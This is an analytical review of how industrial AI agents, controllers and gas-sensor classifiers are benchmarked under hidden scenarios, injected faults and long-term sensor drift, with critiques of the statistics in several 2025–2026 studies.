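A competition at an Indian data-science conference tested whether success on published scenarios carries over to hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered but only 11 completed both the planning and execution tracks. In the planning track, teams rewrote the instructions that a language model uses to split a request into steps. In the execution track, they rewrote the code that carries out the steps. Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B.

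The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden ones. They say the hidden scenarios involved types of equipment the teams had not seen. But one of the hardest has the same number, 411, as a work-order task in the 139-scenario release, so some hidden scenarios may have been less new than the organisers say.

The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, across 13 teams, where 1 means the same order in both and 0 means no relation. Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample that size would detect it only about four times in ten. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues put the 95% interval for execution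 at about −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result only suggestive. By a standard approximation, the interval for planning is about 0.36 to 0.87, so that relation is probably real but could be modest or strong.

The tests were also very short. With 11 scenarios, each one is worth 9.1 percentage points. The public leader in execution fell from the equivalent of eight solved scenarios to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. If a team's true success rate is 55% and the scenarios are independent, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose the teams' true rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and their true order is exactly the same on both sets. The expected correlation between the two sets of scores would still be only about 0.3:

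$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+15^2}\approx 0.31$$

The average planning score fell by 11.3 points from the public to the hidden scenarios. The hidden scenarios may have been harder, but picking each team's best public entry also favours entries that did well on the public set by chance. A planning prompt with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template tied for the best public score, which suggests that the 11 public scenarios could not separate good planners from ordinary ones.

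The final ranking was also sensitive to how the scores were scaled and weighted. The organisers meant a measure of similarity in meaning to count for 10% of each track's score. They left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other components ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of this scale and the weights of the two tracks, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

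### Ranking agents by predictive validity

The ranking method that Patel and colleagues propose in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* relies on predictive validity, the correlation between an agent's rank on familiar cases and its rank on unfamiliar ones. They suggest three ways to make cases unfamiliar:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Which scenarios from the benchmark the agents face | The mix of equipment and tasks |
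| Other equipment | The type of equipment, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps | The benchmark's stored records |
| Altered requests | Wording, machine names, the period asked about, or added irrelevant details | The underlying task |

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so a separate formula is needed to score a single agent c:

$$PV(c)=\alpha\,\bar Y_c-\beta\,\sigma_c-\gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

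Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on familiar cases, σ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual scenarios. An agent therefore loses points for inconsistent results. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ or run the study that would test the idea.

They do state in advance what would count against it. One prediction is that the correlation will be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, since above that level ordinary rankings would carry over well enough. They count the competition's execution result as partial support. But the calculation above shows that short tests can produce a correlation far below 0.85 even when the true ranking carries over perfectly, so the study will need many more scenarios for each agent.

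None of the three tests involves the same plant at a later date. The closest they come is altering the period in a request, for example from "last week" to "two weeks ago to one week ago", which moves the question to another part of the same record. Patel and colleagues also expect a good agent to do equally well on both versions, which assumes that the task is equally hard in both weeks. If a sensor failed between the two weeks, the agent's score could drop because of the failure rather than the changed request.

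AssetOpsBench includes 11 years of work orders, so designers could rank agents on tasks from the first eight years and again on tasks of the same kind from the last three. This test would cover only changes recorded in the work orders, but those changes would at least have happened to the same equipment.

Agents can keep the same ranking over time even as their performance gets much worse. Suppose every candidate agent for the dairy line depends on the same outlet thermometer, and it starts reading two degrees high. All the agents would get worse, but their order may not change. If it doesn't, the correlation would be 1 despite a sharp rise in deployed error. The plant's owner needs to know the size of the error as well as which agent is best, but Patel and colleagues cannot yet link their rankings to results in working plants.

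Rankings can change even between parts of one test. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested how well six language models understand readings from industrial robots, using questions at four levels. The model that led the first three levels came fourth on the last, which required decisions about operating the machine. GPT-5.1 led that level despite trailing on the others. With six models this could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent that reads sensor data well will also act well on it.

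Research on testing agents in general has the same gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers by the main problem each one addresses: behaviour, safety, validity over time, regulation or systems of several agents. It counts 105 papers on behaviour and only 14 on validity over time. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. Only one reviewer screened the papers, but a few doubtful classifications are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

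Mirto and colleagues argue that several assumptions of ordinary software testing fail for agents. Ordinary testing assumes that engineers can reproduce working conditions in a stable test setup, but an agent depends on changing data, outside services and people. It also assumes that engineers can establish correctness before deployment, but an agent's behaviour may drift as its memory, software and workflows change. Mirto and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do, deliberately difficult test runs, monitoring during operation, and evidence that engineers renew after deployment. They constructed their industrial example, so it illustrates the framework but does not test whether the framework prevents failures.

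### Living benchmarks and generated scenarios

Designers of a living benchmark add or replace scenarios when agents may have seen the old answers in training, or when too many agents score near the top. Li and colleagues plan to extend PHMForge with pumps, compressors and hydraulic systems, tasks based on real work orders, and questions about whole fleets of machines. These additions would mostly broaden the range of equipment. The work orders could also show how a plant changes, but only if the designers collected new ones from the same plant over time.

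AssetOpsBench-Live, an online platform by Patel, Zhou and colleagues, runs submitted agents on hidden industrial scenarios. Its evaluation is "real-time" because the platform tests agents as people submit them. Hiding the scenarios makes it harder to tune an agent to the answers, but hidden records can be as old as public ones.

Language models can also write new scenarios much faster than experts can. In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a generator for power transformers, which AssetOpsBench had not covered. It collects information about the equipment from research papers and the benchmark's database, decides how many scenarios of each kind to write, and then writes, checks and repairs them. The improved version produced 50 scenarios in 51 seconds when its equipment profile was already stored, compared with 408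 seconds for the original. Kumar and colleagues rated the quality of its scenarios at 74.2 out of 100, against 73.8 for the original. Most of each score came from language models' judgments, and the comparison did not include scenarios written by experts.

The value of such a generator depends on its data. When a scenario refers to actual readings, the generator chooses from machines, sensors and dates already in the database. One example is to compare gases in a transformer's oil between 15 and 19 January 2024. More questions about that week would not show what has happened to the transformer since. The generator can also put invented readings into a question, but these are in effect stress cases, with the limits described earlier. If engineers connected it to a database that kept receiving new readings, it could write questions about the plant's current condition.

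Knowing the right answers would be harder. In the January 2024 scenario, the agent must also predict the next type of work order. According to the generated description, a good answer involves retrieving the gas readings, comparing them, and calling the prediction tool. An agent could get full marks for following these steps even if its prediction turned out to be wrong. To score the prediction itself, the designers would have to wait for the next work order.

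New editions also make scores harder to compare. AssetOpsBench has had editions with 139, 141 and 467 scenarios, so a percentage means little without the edition. Patel and colleagues also tested agents on 15 scenarios about air compressors on metro trains, where they completed 26.7%, and on 42 from a working maintenance system, where they got more than 90% correct. Suppose an agent completes 65% of the 141 scenarios and matches those results on the additional ones. With no change in the agent or any plant, adding the compressor scenarios would lower its score to 61%, while adding the maintenance scenarios instead, at 90% correct, would raise it to 71%.

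The same answers could get different scores if a later edition of AssetOpsBench used a different model to judge them. Before choosing Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, Patel and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 and found that it matched expert assessments only 69% of the time.

Designers could solve part of this problem by running one unchanged agent on both editions with the same judge. If it scored 65% on the old edition and 58% on the new one, the new edition was harder for that agent, and designers could compare other agents with it on the new edition alone. To attribute the seven-point drop to changes in the plant, they would also have to choose scenarios the same way each time, for example by drawing a random sample of each year's alerts from the same chillers. If they picked the most interesting faults instead, the score could fall because the engineers had become better at finding difficult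 questions.

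## Experiments that expose agents to simulated drift and wear

Fault injection tests how an agent would cope if its own plant changed, which testing it on more machines or newer records does not show. Researchers make one change, such as adding two degrees to a simulated thermometer's readings, and keep everything else the same. If the agent performs worse than in an undisturbed run, the injected change was the cause. Repeating the test with larger changes shows how much further performance falls.

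All the experiments described here used recorded data or simulations. The systems range from anomaly detectors, which only raise alarms, to language-model agents that operate pumps and valves.

### Drifting and noisy sensors

An anomaly detector reads many sensors at once and raises an alarm when their combined pattern looks abnormal. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, tested 14 detectors on seven sets of recordings, including a water-treatment testbed, a simulated chemical process, a steam turbine and generators at nuclear plants. They trained the detectors on normal operation and fixed the alarm thresholds in advance. Then they disturbed the test recordings in several ways, without recalibrating anything:

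| Disturbance | Effect on the readings |
|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random errors, scaled to each sensor's normal variation |
| Dropout | Sets 10% of the sensors to zero |
| Linear drift | Multiplies each reading by 1 + kt |
| Logarithmic drift | Multiplies each reading by 1 + k₀ log(k₁t) |

Here t counts time steps within a window, the short stretch of recording that a detector processes at once, and the k values set the strength. Logarithmic drift grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The protocol also includes time shifts, but the main results don't include separate scores for them.

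Noise reversed the ranking of some detectors. These are F1 scores on the water-treatment recordings:

| Detector | Clean recordings | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| GBAD | 0.804 | 0.677 |
| USAD | 0.763 | 0.755 |
| MTAD-GAT | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| STGAT-MAD | 0.759 | 0.680 |

Of these four, GBAD performed best on clean recordings and worst on noisy ones. Drift lowered its score by about 7%, less than noise did.

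The effect of drift also depended heavily on the plant. GANF is a detector that estimates how probable each set of readings is. Under logarithmic drift at the water-treatment testbed, its score fell only from 0.795 to 0.783. On the generator recordings and those from a small water-circulation rig, its score collapsed towards zero even when the drift was small, so testing it only on the water-treatment data would not have revealed the problem.

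The GANF detector normally learns from data which sensors influence one another. Zhevnenko and colleagues replaced this learned network with a fixed one to make the detector faster, and its score on clean water-treatment recordings rose by 0.5–1%. But logarithmic drift lowered the fixed version's score by 0.07–0.08 points, compared with about 0.01 for the original.

Switching off one sensor channel even raised GBAD's score from about 0.38 to 0.58 on one of the power-plant datasets, presumably because that channel's readings had been distorting its results. The paper attributes this result to the generators, but the starting score matches the steam turbine. The experiment does not measure recovery, because the detectors could not learn during the test.

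### Learning to control a weakening machine

Störck and colleagues, who described the unevenly worn transport carts, study controllers that keep learning while the machine changes without warning, possibly at every step.

Many learned controllers keep an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the controller updates the estimate with the reward r that it received:

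$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

The new state is s′, α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The simplest version stores the estimates in a table, and each update corrects only the estimate for the state the controller has just visited. The controller's estimates for other states become outdated as the machine wears.

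Space-sampled Value Decay adds a forgetting step. The controller picks a state at random from all possible states, whether or not it has been there recently, and moves the estimates for every action in that state slightly towards a baseline b:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta b\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Ordinary learning continues in the states that the controller still visits and can restore those estimates, while estimates for the other states fade. After τ forgetting steps, a fraction (1 − η)^τ of an old estimate remains. With η = 0.015, a value used in several of the tests, half remains after 46 steps and about 5% after 200.

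Störck and colleagues add a term to the neural network's training loss because the network has no table of separate entries to change. This term penalises differences between the network's estimates for randomly chosen states and the partly forgotten values.

Forgetting does not always improve an estimate. Let ε be the estimate's error when the controller last updated it, and Δ the most that the true value can change in one step. After τ steps, the old estimate could be wrong by up to |ε| + Δτ. If that is more than the baseline's distance from the true value, complete forgetting minimises the worst-case error bound. Otherwise, keeping the old estimate does. The controller usually can't determine which case applies, so it forgets gradually.

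Störck and colleagues tested this on six small tasks. In three of them, the physics changed gradually over a million steps, and in the others the goal changed. The scores below are average rewards over the whole run, so higher is better:

| Task | Injected change | Learning stopped early | Ordinary learning | With forgetting | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pushing force falls from 10 to as little as 0.9 | 49 | 99 | 394 | 476 |
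| Drive a weak car up a hill | Engine force falls by up to a quarter | −200 | −187 | −177 | −148 |
| Balance a pendulum on a cart | Cart's mass falls from 10.5 to as little as 0.5 | 390 | 945 | 984 | 860 |

PPO is an established learning method that uses only recent experience, so old records cannot mislead it.

The pendulum task gives the clearest evidence of harm from an unnoticed change. The controller that stopped learning after 100,000 steps did much worse as the cart became lighter, while those that kept learning did well for most of the run. The hill task provides little evidence about drift. Its lowest possible score is −200, so a controller that averaged −200 over the whole run had almost never reached the top, even when the engine was near full strength.

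Forgetting improved on ordinary learning in all six tasks, but it also helped in most of them when the environment didn't change, so not all of the gain came from coping with drift. It had the best average rank of all the methods, though its narrow lead over PPO was not statistically significant.

### Language-model agents and failing equipment

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents for fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a plant running safely after something breaks. Conventional software first detects the fault and sends the agents a diagnosis. One agent then chooses a target state for the plant, and another chooses the pump and valve settings. A simulator tests the settings before they reach the plant. If the settings fail the test, the agents receive an explanation and try again. After too many failures, a safety system takes over.

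The plants were themselves simulations of a four-tank mixing unit and a chemical reactor. Each of two small language models faced each fault ten times, and both controlled the plants reliably when there was no fault. A run succeeded if the agents found settings that passed the checks within the allowed number of attempts:

| Plant | Injected fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Failed pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
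| Mixing unit | Degraded pump | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Fouling | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 4/10 | 10/10 |

(The paper reports 51 successes in 60 runs for GPT-4o-mini on the mixing unit, but the five faults add up to 41 in 50. The total probably includes the ten runs without a fault.)

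GPT-4o-mini handled a failed pump better than a degraded one. In the degraded-pump runs, it turned on every device it needed but often turned on the weakened main pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it sometimes rerouted the liquid even though the normal route still worked. Given an explanation of its error, it recovered 44% of the runs that needed a correction with the degraded pump and 33% with the faulty sensor.

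In the fouling test, deposits reduced the reactor's cooling until the temperature kept rising with the cooling valve almost fully open. The agent regained control by reducing the flow of raw material, which lowered both the heat generated and the amount of product made. A score based only on safe recoveries would not account for the lost production.

Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. A more lasting limitation is that the simulator used to check actions already included the injected fault. Vyas and colleagues note that it can only test actions against faults someone has already modelled, so it can't test them against wear that nobody has noticed.

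Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared two planners for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and place it in a target zone. One was the language model Llama 3, and the other was a conventional script that always produced a correct plan. Each planner made 75 attempts, and each attempt was paired with one by the other planner that had the same starting position and injected fault.

With no fault, both planners succeeded every time. When the grip slipped in two, three or four of five attempts, both succeeded in three, two and one, respectively. When an error moved the arm's targets out of reach, neither succeeded. Across the 60 pairs of attempts with no fault, a physical fault or a sensor fault, both planners succeeded in the same 33.

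Joy concludes that the language model showed no reasoning deficit under these faults. But the experiment barely tested this, because the model made its plan before the grip slipped and had no routine for picking up a dropped block. The result shows that engineers should not blame the language model for every failure of the system around it. Without the script for comparison, the drop from 100% success to 20% could have looked like bad planning.

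The remaining fault corrupted the text of the plan. The language model failed all 15 attempts because a format check rejected its damaged plans before the arm moved. The script, which never wrote its plan as text, was unaffected and succeeded in all 15. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in how plans pass from the model to the robot, but not a difference in how well the model and the script plan.

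### Tools and rules that change without notice

Agents also depend on software, and experiments outside industrial settings have examined what happens when that software changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, the written procedures that language-model agents reuse. Its benchmark, DriftBench, is based on software engineering skills.

Fan and colleagues distinguish operational details, which a skill needs to work, from incidental ones. A version number is operational if the skill installs that exact version of a program, but incidental if it appears only in a comment. On the dairy line, a skill for ordering a thermometer check might contain two web addresses, one for the maintenance system and one for background reading. If both addresses change, only the change to the maintenance system's address breaks the skill.

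DriftBench has 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. The change breaks the skill in 281 pairs, including 107 with real changes from software registries and changelogs, and the skill still works in the other 599. Fan and colleagues' program uses a language model to identify the operational details and then checks only those. It raised no false alarms on the 599 pairs where the skill still works, while checking every detail had a false-alarm rate of 40%. Of the 599 pairs, 349 were identical or reformatted copies. The other 250 are a harder test, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

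With the best of five language models, the program found 76% of the known breaks. In a separate scan of 49 skills against live sources, 22 contained at least one outdated operational detail, and the program flagged 12 of them. DriftBench does not measure how much worse an agent performs when it follows an outdated skill.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, do measure performance. They gave 20 language models a series of tasks in 18 simulated software environments and made 26 unannounced changes, such as moving a resource or altering a rule. One environment is a factory system in which the agent closes production orders after checking materials, equipment and quality. The agents could save notes between tasks, and a second series of runs erased those notes each time. For three of the strongest models, the scores out of 100 were:

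| Model | All tasks, notes erased | All tasks, notes kept | First task affected by a change, notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

Some of the drop in the last column may be because the affected tasks were harder. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues also compared the two series on the same tasks. Before the tools changed, keeping notes gave agents a large advantage over erasing them. The advantage shrank by 37 points on the first affected task and was still 9 points below its earlier level on the fourth. When resources had moved or been renamed, the advantage shrank by 36 points but had almost fully returned by the fourth task.

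The agents updated their notes more slowly. Huang and colleagues looked at 487 cases in which the notes had been right before a change. The agents had correctly recorded 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the information that was still valid, so their main problem was failing to replace old information. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) also found that skills gathered earlier did not consistently help agents adapt when their tools changed.

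These are recent models, so the results are strong evidence that capable agents can still be misled by an unannounced change. But these agents could usually find out what had changed by using their tools, whereas the dairy's agent could not discover that its thermometer was drifting by reading it again.

Help from people has limits too. In *DomusMind* by Xu, Wan and Xue (2026), a simulated smart-home agent decides each hour whether to carry out a suggested action, ask the resident, wait or do nothing. The best policy kept updating its estimate of the resident's preferences and asked when unsure. The results table covers rules and statistical models, not language models. The best policy's success rate changed as follows:

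| Injected change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's preferences | 80% | 80% |
| Device reliability | 78% | 57% |
| Both | 80% | 45% |

After the devices became unreliable, the agent took an average of 75 simulated hours to return to 90% of its earlier success rate, though the time varied widely between runs. Asking residents what they want does not repair a faulty lock, and an operator's approval likewise would not make the dairy's worn valve pass more steam.

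Xu and colleagues also tested a policy that knew the resident's true preferences, and its success rate fell from 51% to 26% when devices became unreliable. Comparing this policy with the best one is less informative than it looks, because it never asked for confirmation in that test, while the best policy asked about 79% of the suggested actions and so learned whether the resident approved each one.

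### Cause and dose

Injecting changes is a good way to establish cause because the researcher controls when a change begins and what else happens. Engineers can use a simulator to introduce changes one at a time, even when those changes occur together in a real plant.

Determining how a simulated disturbance affects a system requires measuring the disturbance the system received. Joy planned to delay the robot's view of the block by 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the delay was 0.5 seconds in every run. The block's apparent position was off by 2.5 centimetres, a small enough error for the gripper to pick it up every time. Someone who saw only the planned delays would have concluded that the robot could tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds.

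The grip-slip test has a similar problem. Joy's formula gives slip probabilities of 38%, 66% and 95%, but the paper lists them as 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%. Five attempts at each level are too few to show which figures are right, so relating success to the number of slips that occurred is safer than relating it to the planned probability.

Vyas and colleagues do not state how badly they degraded the pumps, so plant operators can't tell from GPT-4o-mini's five failures in ten whether to worry about a pump that has lost 10% of its flow or only about one that has lost half. Researchers could find out, at least for the simulated plant, by testing several measured levels of wear.

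### Form, speed and combination

Real drift may differ in form from injected drift. In the anomaly-detector tests, drift builds up within each window and starts again in the next. If a real sensor drifts by 2% over a year, its reading changes by about six millionths of a percent in a 100-second window. All the readings in that window would be wrong by almost the same amount, with no visible slope. A detector that handles a slope well may not handle a constant error, or the reverse.

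Zhevnenko and colleagues appear to apply drift after rescaling the readings so that each sensor's average is zero. Because the drift multiplies the readings, a sensor at its usual average would show no drift, whereas a thermometer that reads two degrees high is wrong at its usual temperature too.

The speed of change affects how well a learning controller can keep up. In Störck and colleagues' pole task, the pushing force reaches its minimum after about 450,000 steps on average. If the dairy's agent acted every five seconds, those steps would take 26 days. A steam valve would normally take far longer to wear that much, so the agent would have more time to learn, but it would have no time to adapt to a sudden repair.

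The effects of combined changes are harder to predict. Zhevnenko and colleagues found that drift and dropout together reduced performance about as much as the worse of the two alone. Their worked example uses recordings from computer servers, where neither disturbance had much effect and the scores of two detectors changed by only about 1%. Joy also found the same success rate when delayed vision was combined with a slipping grip as with the slipping grip alone, but each planner made only five attempts.

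Testing each fault separately can miss failures that occur when faults together push equipment past its limit. Suppose the dairy's steam valve is normally 60% open. Deposits on the plates require opening it another 25 percentage points, and wear requires another 20. The agent can compensate for either problem alone, but compensating for both would require the valve to be 105% open.

None of the experiments described here changes a factory's product mix, so they provide no direct evidence about agents that schedule production or send jobs to machines. Engineers could easily set up an experiment that does in a simulator, by keeping the machines the same and replacing September's orders with December's. The result would depend on whether the simulator had realistic changeover times and heating properties for each product.

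Even a perfect experiment gives only the error at each dose, so to estimate the deployed error, engineers also need to know how often each dose occurs, just as they need to know each product's share. Suppose tests show that the dairy's agent makes errors on 4% of batches with an accurate thermometer, 40% when it reads one degree high and 100% when it reads two degrees high. If these conditions hold 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the time, the deployed error is about 5%. If they hold 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, it is about 14%. The injected faults are the same in both cases, so engineers need records from real thermometers to tell which shares are closer to the truth.

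## Long-term records of sensor drift

Checking a sensor repeatedly against a known reference shows how often it reads wrong and by how much. Researchers have done this with gas sensors for up to three years at a time by exposing them to known gases in a laboratory. The systems that read these sensors are classifiers, which identify the gas but take no action, so the results apply to tools that an industrial agent might call rather than to agents themselves.

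### Sixteen gas sensors over three years

From January 2008 to February 2011, a laboratory at the University of California San Diego exposed the same 16 sensors to ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene. Each sensor has a heated layer of metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes on contact with a gas. The resulting dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches ordered by time.

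*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how each measurement was made. Dry air flowed through a sealed chamber for 50 seconds, then one gas at a set concentration for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. The gases came in random order, and the heater voltage and flow rate stayed constant. Eight numbers describe the response of each of the 16 sensors, including how much its resistance changed and how the resistance rose and fell, so a classifier receives 128 numbers per measurement. Because the laboratory controlled the gas and its concentration, a changed response to the same mixture suggests that the sensors have changed, whereas in a plant the product could have changed instead.

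*Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, the 2012 paper that introduced the recordings, found that drift made classifiers worse and that a weighted combination of classifiers from different periods coped better. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They first used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the measurements at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Then they trained on the first five batches (months 1–16) and tested on the last five (months 17–36). The F1 scores were:

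| Classifier | Random division | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Combination from 2012 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC | 0.99 | 0.76 |

AutoML-DC, Schaller and colleagues' own method, automatically searches for a good mixture of models. Its score fell the least, but seeing only the score of 0.99 would still have badly misled a user. The 2012 combination relies on classifiers from different periods, and in this test it had none from after month 16.

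Besides drift, the two periods differ in their mix of gases. *Anchor PCA* (2026) charts the share of each gas in each batch, and the shares vary widely. Toluene accounts for 79 of the 3,633 measurements in the first five batches (2%) and 1,754 of the 10,277 in the last five (17%). The classifiers therefore had few examples of a gas that later became common, much like the dairy's agent with eggnog. But a classifier that missed every toluene measurement and got the rest right would still have a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of about 0.83. The random forest's recall was 0.57, so much of its decline must have another cause, most likely drift.

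Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network on the first two months alone. It identified 92.6% of other measurements from those months but averaged only 38.7% over the nine later batches, where guessing among six gases would give about 17%. They then tried giving it more data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on later batches |
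|---|---|
| First batch only | 38.7% |
| First batch, plus the model's own guesses as labels for the new batch | 37.5% |
| First batch, plus true labels for up to 20% of the new batch | 47.9% |
| All earlier batches | 89.0% |
| All earlier batches, plus true labels for up to 20% of the new batch | 97.3% |

Labels from all the earlier batches helped far more than a few labels from the new batch. A plant whose outcome labels arrive late or never may not be able to collect labels from every earlier batch. The model's own guesses did not work as a substitute for real labels, probably because many of the guesses were wrong.

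Even the 38.7% figure includes some correction for drift. Kim and colleagues subtract each sensor's median over a batch from its readings, which a plant could do only after the batch was complete. The median also depends on which gases the batch contains, so a change in the mix can shift the corrected readings even if the sensors have not drifted.

The recordings also contain errors. *Real-Time Correction and Long-Term Drift Compensation in MOS Gas Sensor Arrays* (Dong and Han, 2025) reports missing values, wrong signs and misplaced decimal points. A misplaced decimal point can make a classifier fail even when the sensor has not aged.

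Published gains on these data can be hard to compare. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) proposes a classifier that keeps adjusting itself without labels. The classifier beat four alternatives, but the paper reports each method's result only for the gas on which that method did best, so a method could look good while failing on the other five.

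*Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) describes a newer dataset from different hardware, a commercial device with 62 metal-oxide sensors that made 700 recordings of three substances over 12 months. In *LDAC-Net* (2026), four standard neural networks reached 43–59% accuracy on the raw readings, and the paper's own network reached 70.6%. These scores alone don't measure drift, because some samples might be hard to tell apart even with new sensors.

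### A gas identified before its release

A second gas-sensor dataset shows how drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. Researchers placed 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel and made 18,000 recordings of ten gases over 16 months. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds.

In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) read the recording times from the file names. These showed that the dataset's creators had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and never alternated them between trials. The sensors' clean-air readings drifted over that time, so each gas had a different typical clean-air reading.

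Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, when the tunnel contained no gas. The classifier identified the gas that was about to arrive with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting value. This reduced accuracy at the first instant to chance, but by five seconds, well before any gas, accuracy was clearly above chance again. The sensors also drift within a single recording, and the pattern of this short-term drift had changed over the months.

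To find out how well the sensors could really identify gases, Dennler and colleagues picked three gases measured close together in time. They left out the sensor with the most drift and subtracted the starting values. Before the gas arrived, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and afterwards it rose to slightly above 60%. The same kind of classifier had reached nearly 100% on all ten gases, which is a harder task. Some of the difference may come from the position of the chosen sensors, which were off to one side and probably received less gas.

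Dennler and colleagues counted 17 publications that had tested gas recognition on the wind-tunnel dataset and whose results might be too optimistic. Dong and Han mistakenly apply this finding to the three-year dataset. Researchers still use the wind-tunnel data, for example in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025).

### Why a random split hides drift

Imagine a sensor that cannot tell gas A from gas B, because each adds 5 units to its reading. Its clean-air reading drifts upwards, and the researchers measure A in January and B in March:

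| Month | Clean-air reading | Gas | Reading with gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | A | 105 |
| March | 110 | B | 115 |
| May | 120 | A and B | 125 |

A classifier that labels readings below 110 as A and those above 110 as B gets every January and March measurement right. It would also score 100% on a random fifth of those measurements held out as a test. In May it labels every measurement B and is right half the time, which is the highest accuracy this sensor could support.

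The random test fails to expose this because almost every test measurement has a near twin in the training set. With 80% of measurements used for training, the chance that at least one of a test measurement's two immediate neighbours is among them is about

$$1-0.2^2=96\%$$

The classifier only has to recognise roughly when a measurement took place, and the date gives away the gas.

Alternating the gases removes this shortcut. If the researchers had measured both A and B in January, the sensor would have read 105 for both, and no division of the data would have made it look useful. But a random split can still overstate how well a model will work in use, because it puts examples from every stage of drift into the training set, and a deployed model has no examples from the months ahead. In the three-year recordings, the gases came in random order, yet the classifiers did much worse when the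 test months came after the training months.

Training on earlier records and testing on later ones is closer to real use. It wouldn't solve the problem with the wind-tunnel data, because the later period would contain gases that were absent from the classifier's training data. The dairy could have a similar problem with a single year of records. It makes eggnog only from autumn onwards, so if the thermometer drifted during the year, a model could learn to associate eggnog with the thermometer's autumn error. Records from several years would help to separate the effects of eggnog production from those of drift.

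The effect was smaller in medical data. *Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) used a 17-channel gas sensor to record the breath of 1,234 patients over 13 weeks, and tested ten methods of detecting disease from the recordings. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the models were tested on weeks not used for training than when the data were split at random. Drift may not be the only cause, since different weeks brought different patients and the last two weeks were recorded at another hospital. Some test weeks also came before the training weeks, so the study measures the effect of separation in time more than the effect of sensor ageing.

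### Unchanged models in a mine after 34 months

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tests neural networks that work out a person's location underground from a phone's magnetic sensor. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently along each stretch of a mine, but the distortions are about as small as the phone's measurement errors. Two people walked through a historic silver mine in Germany with three phones. The networks had to distinguish 95 classes, most of which combined a 25-metre stretch with a walking direction.

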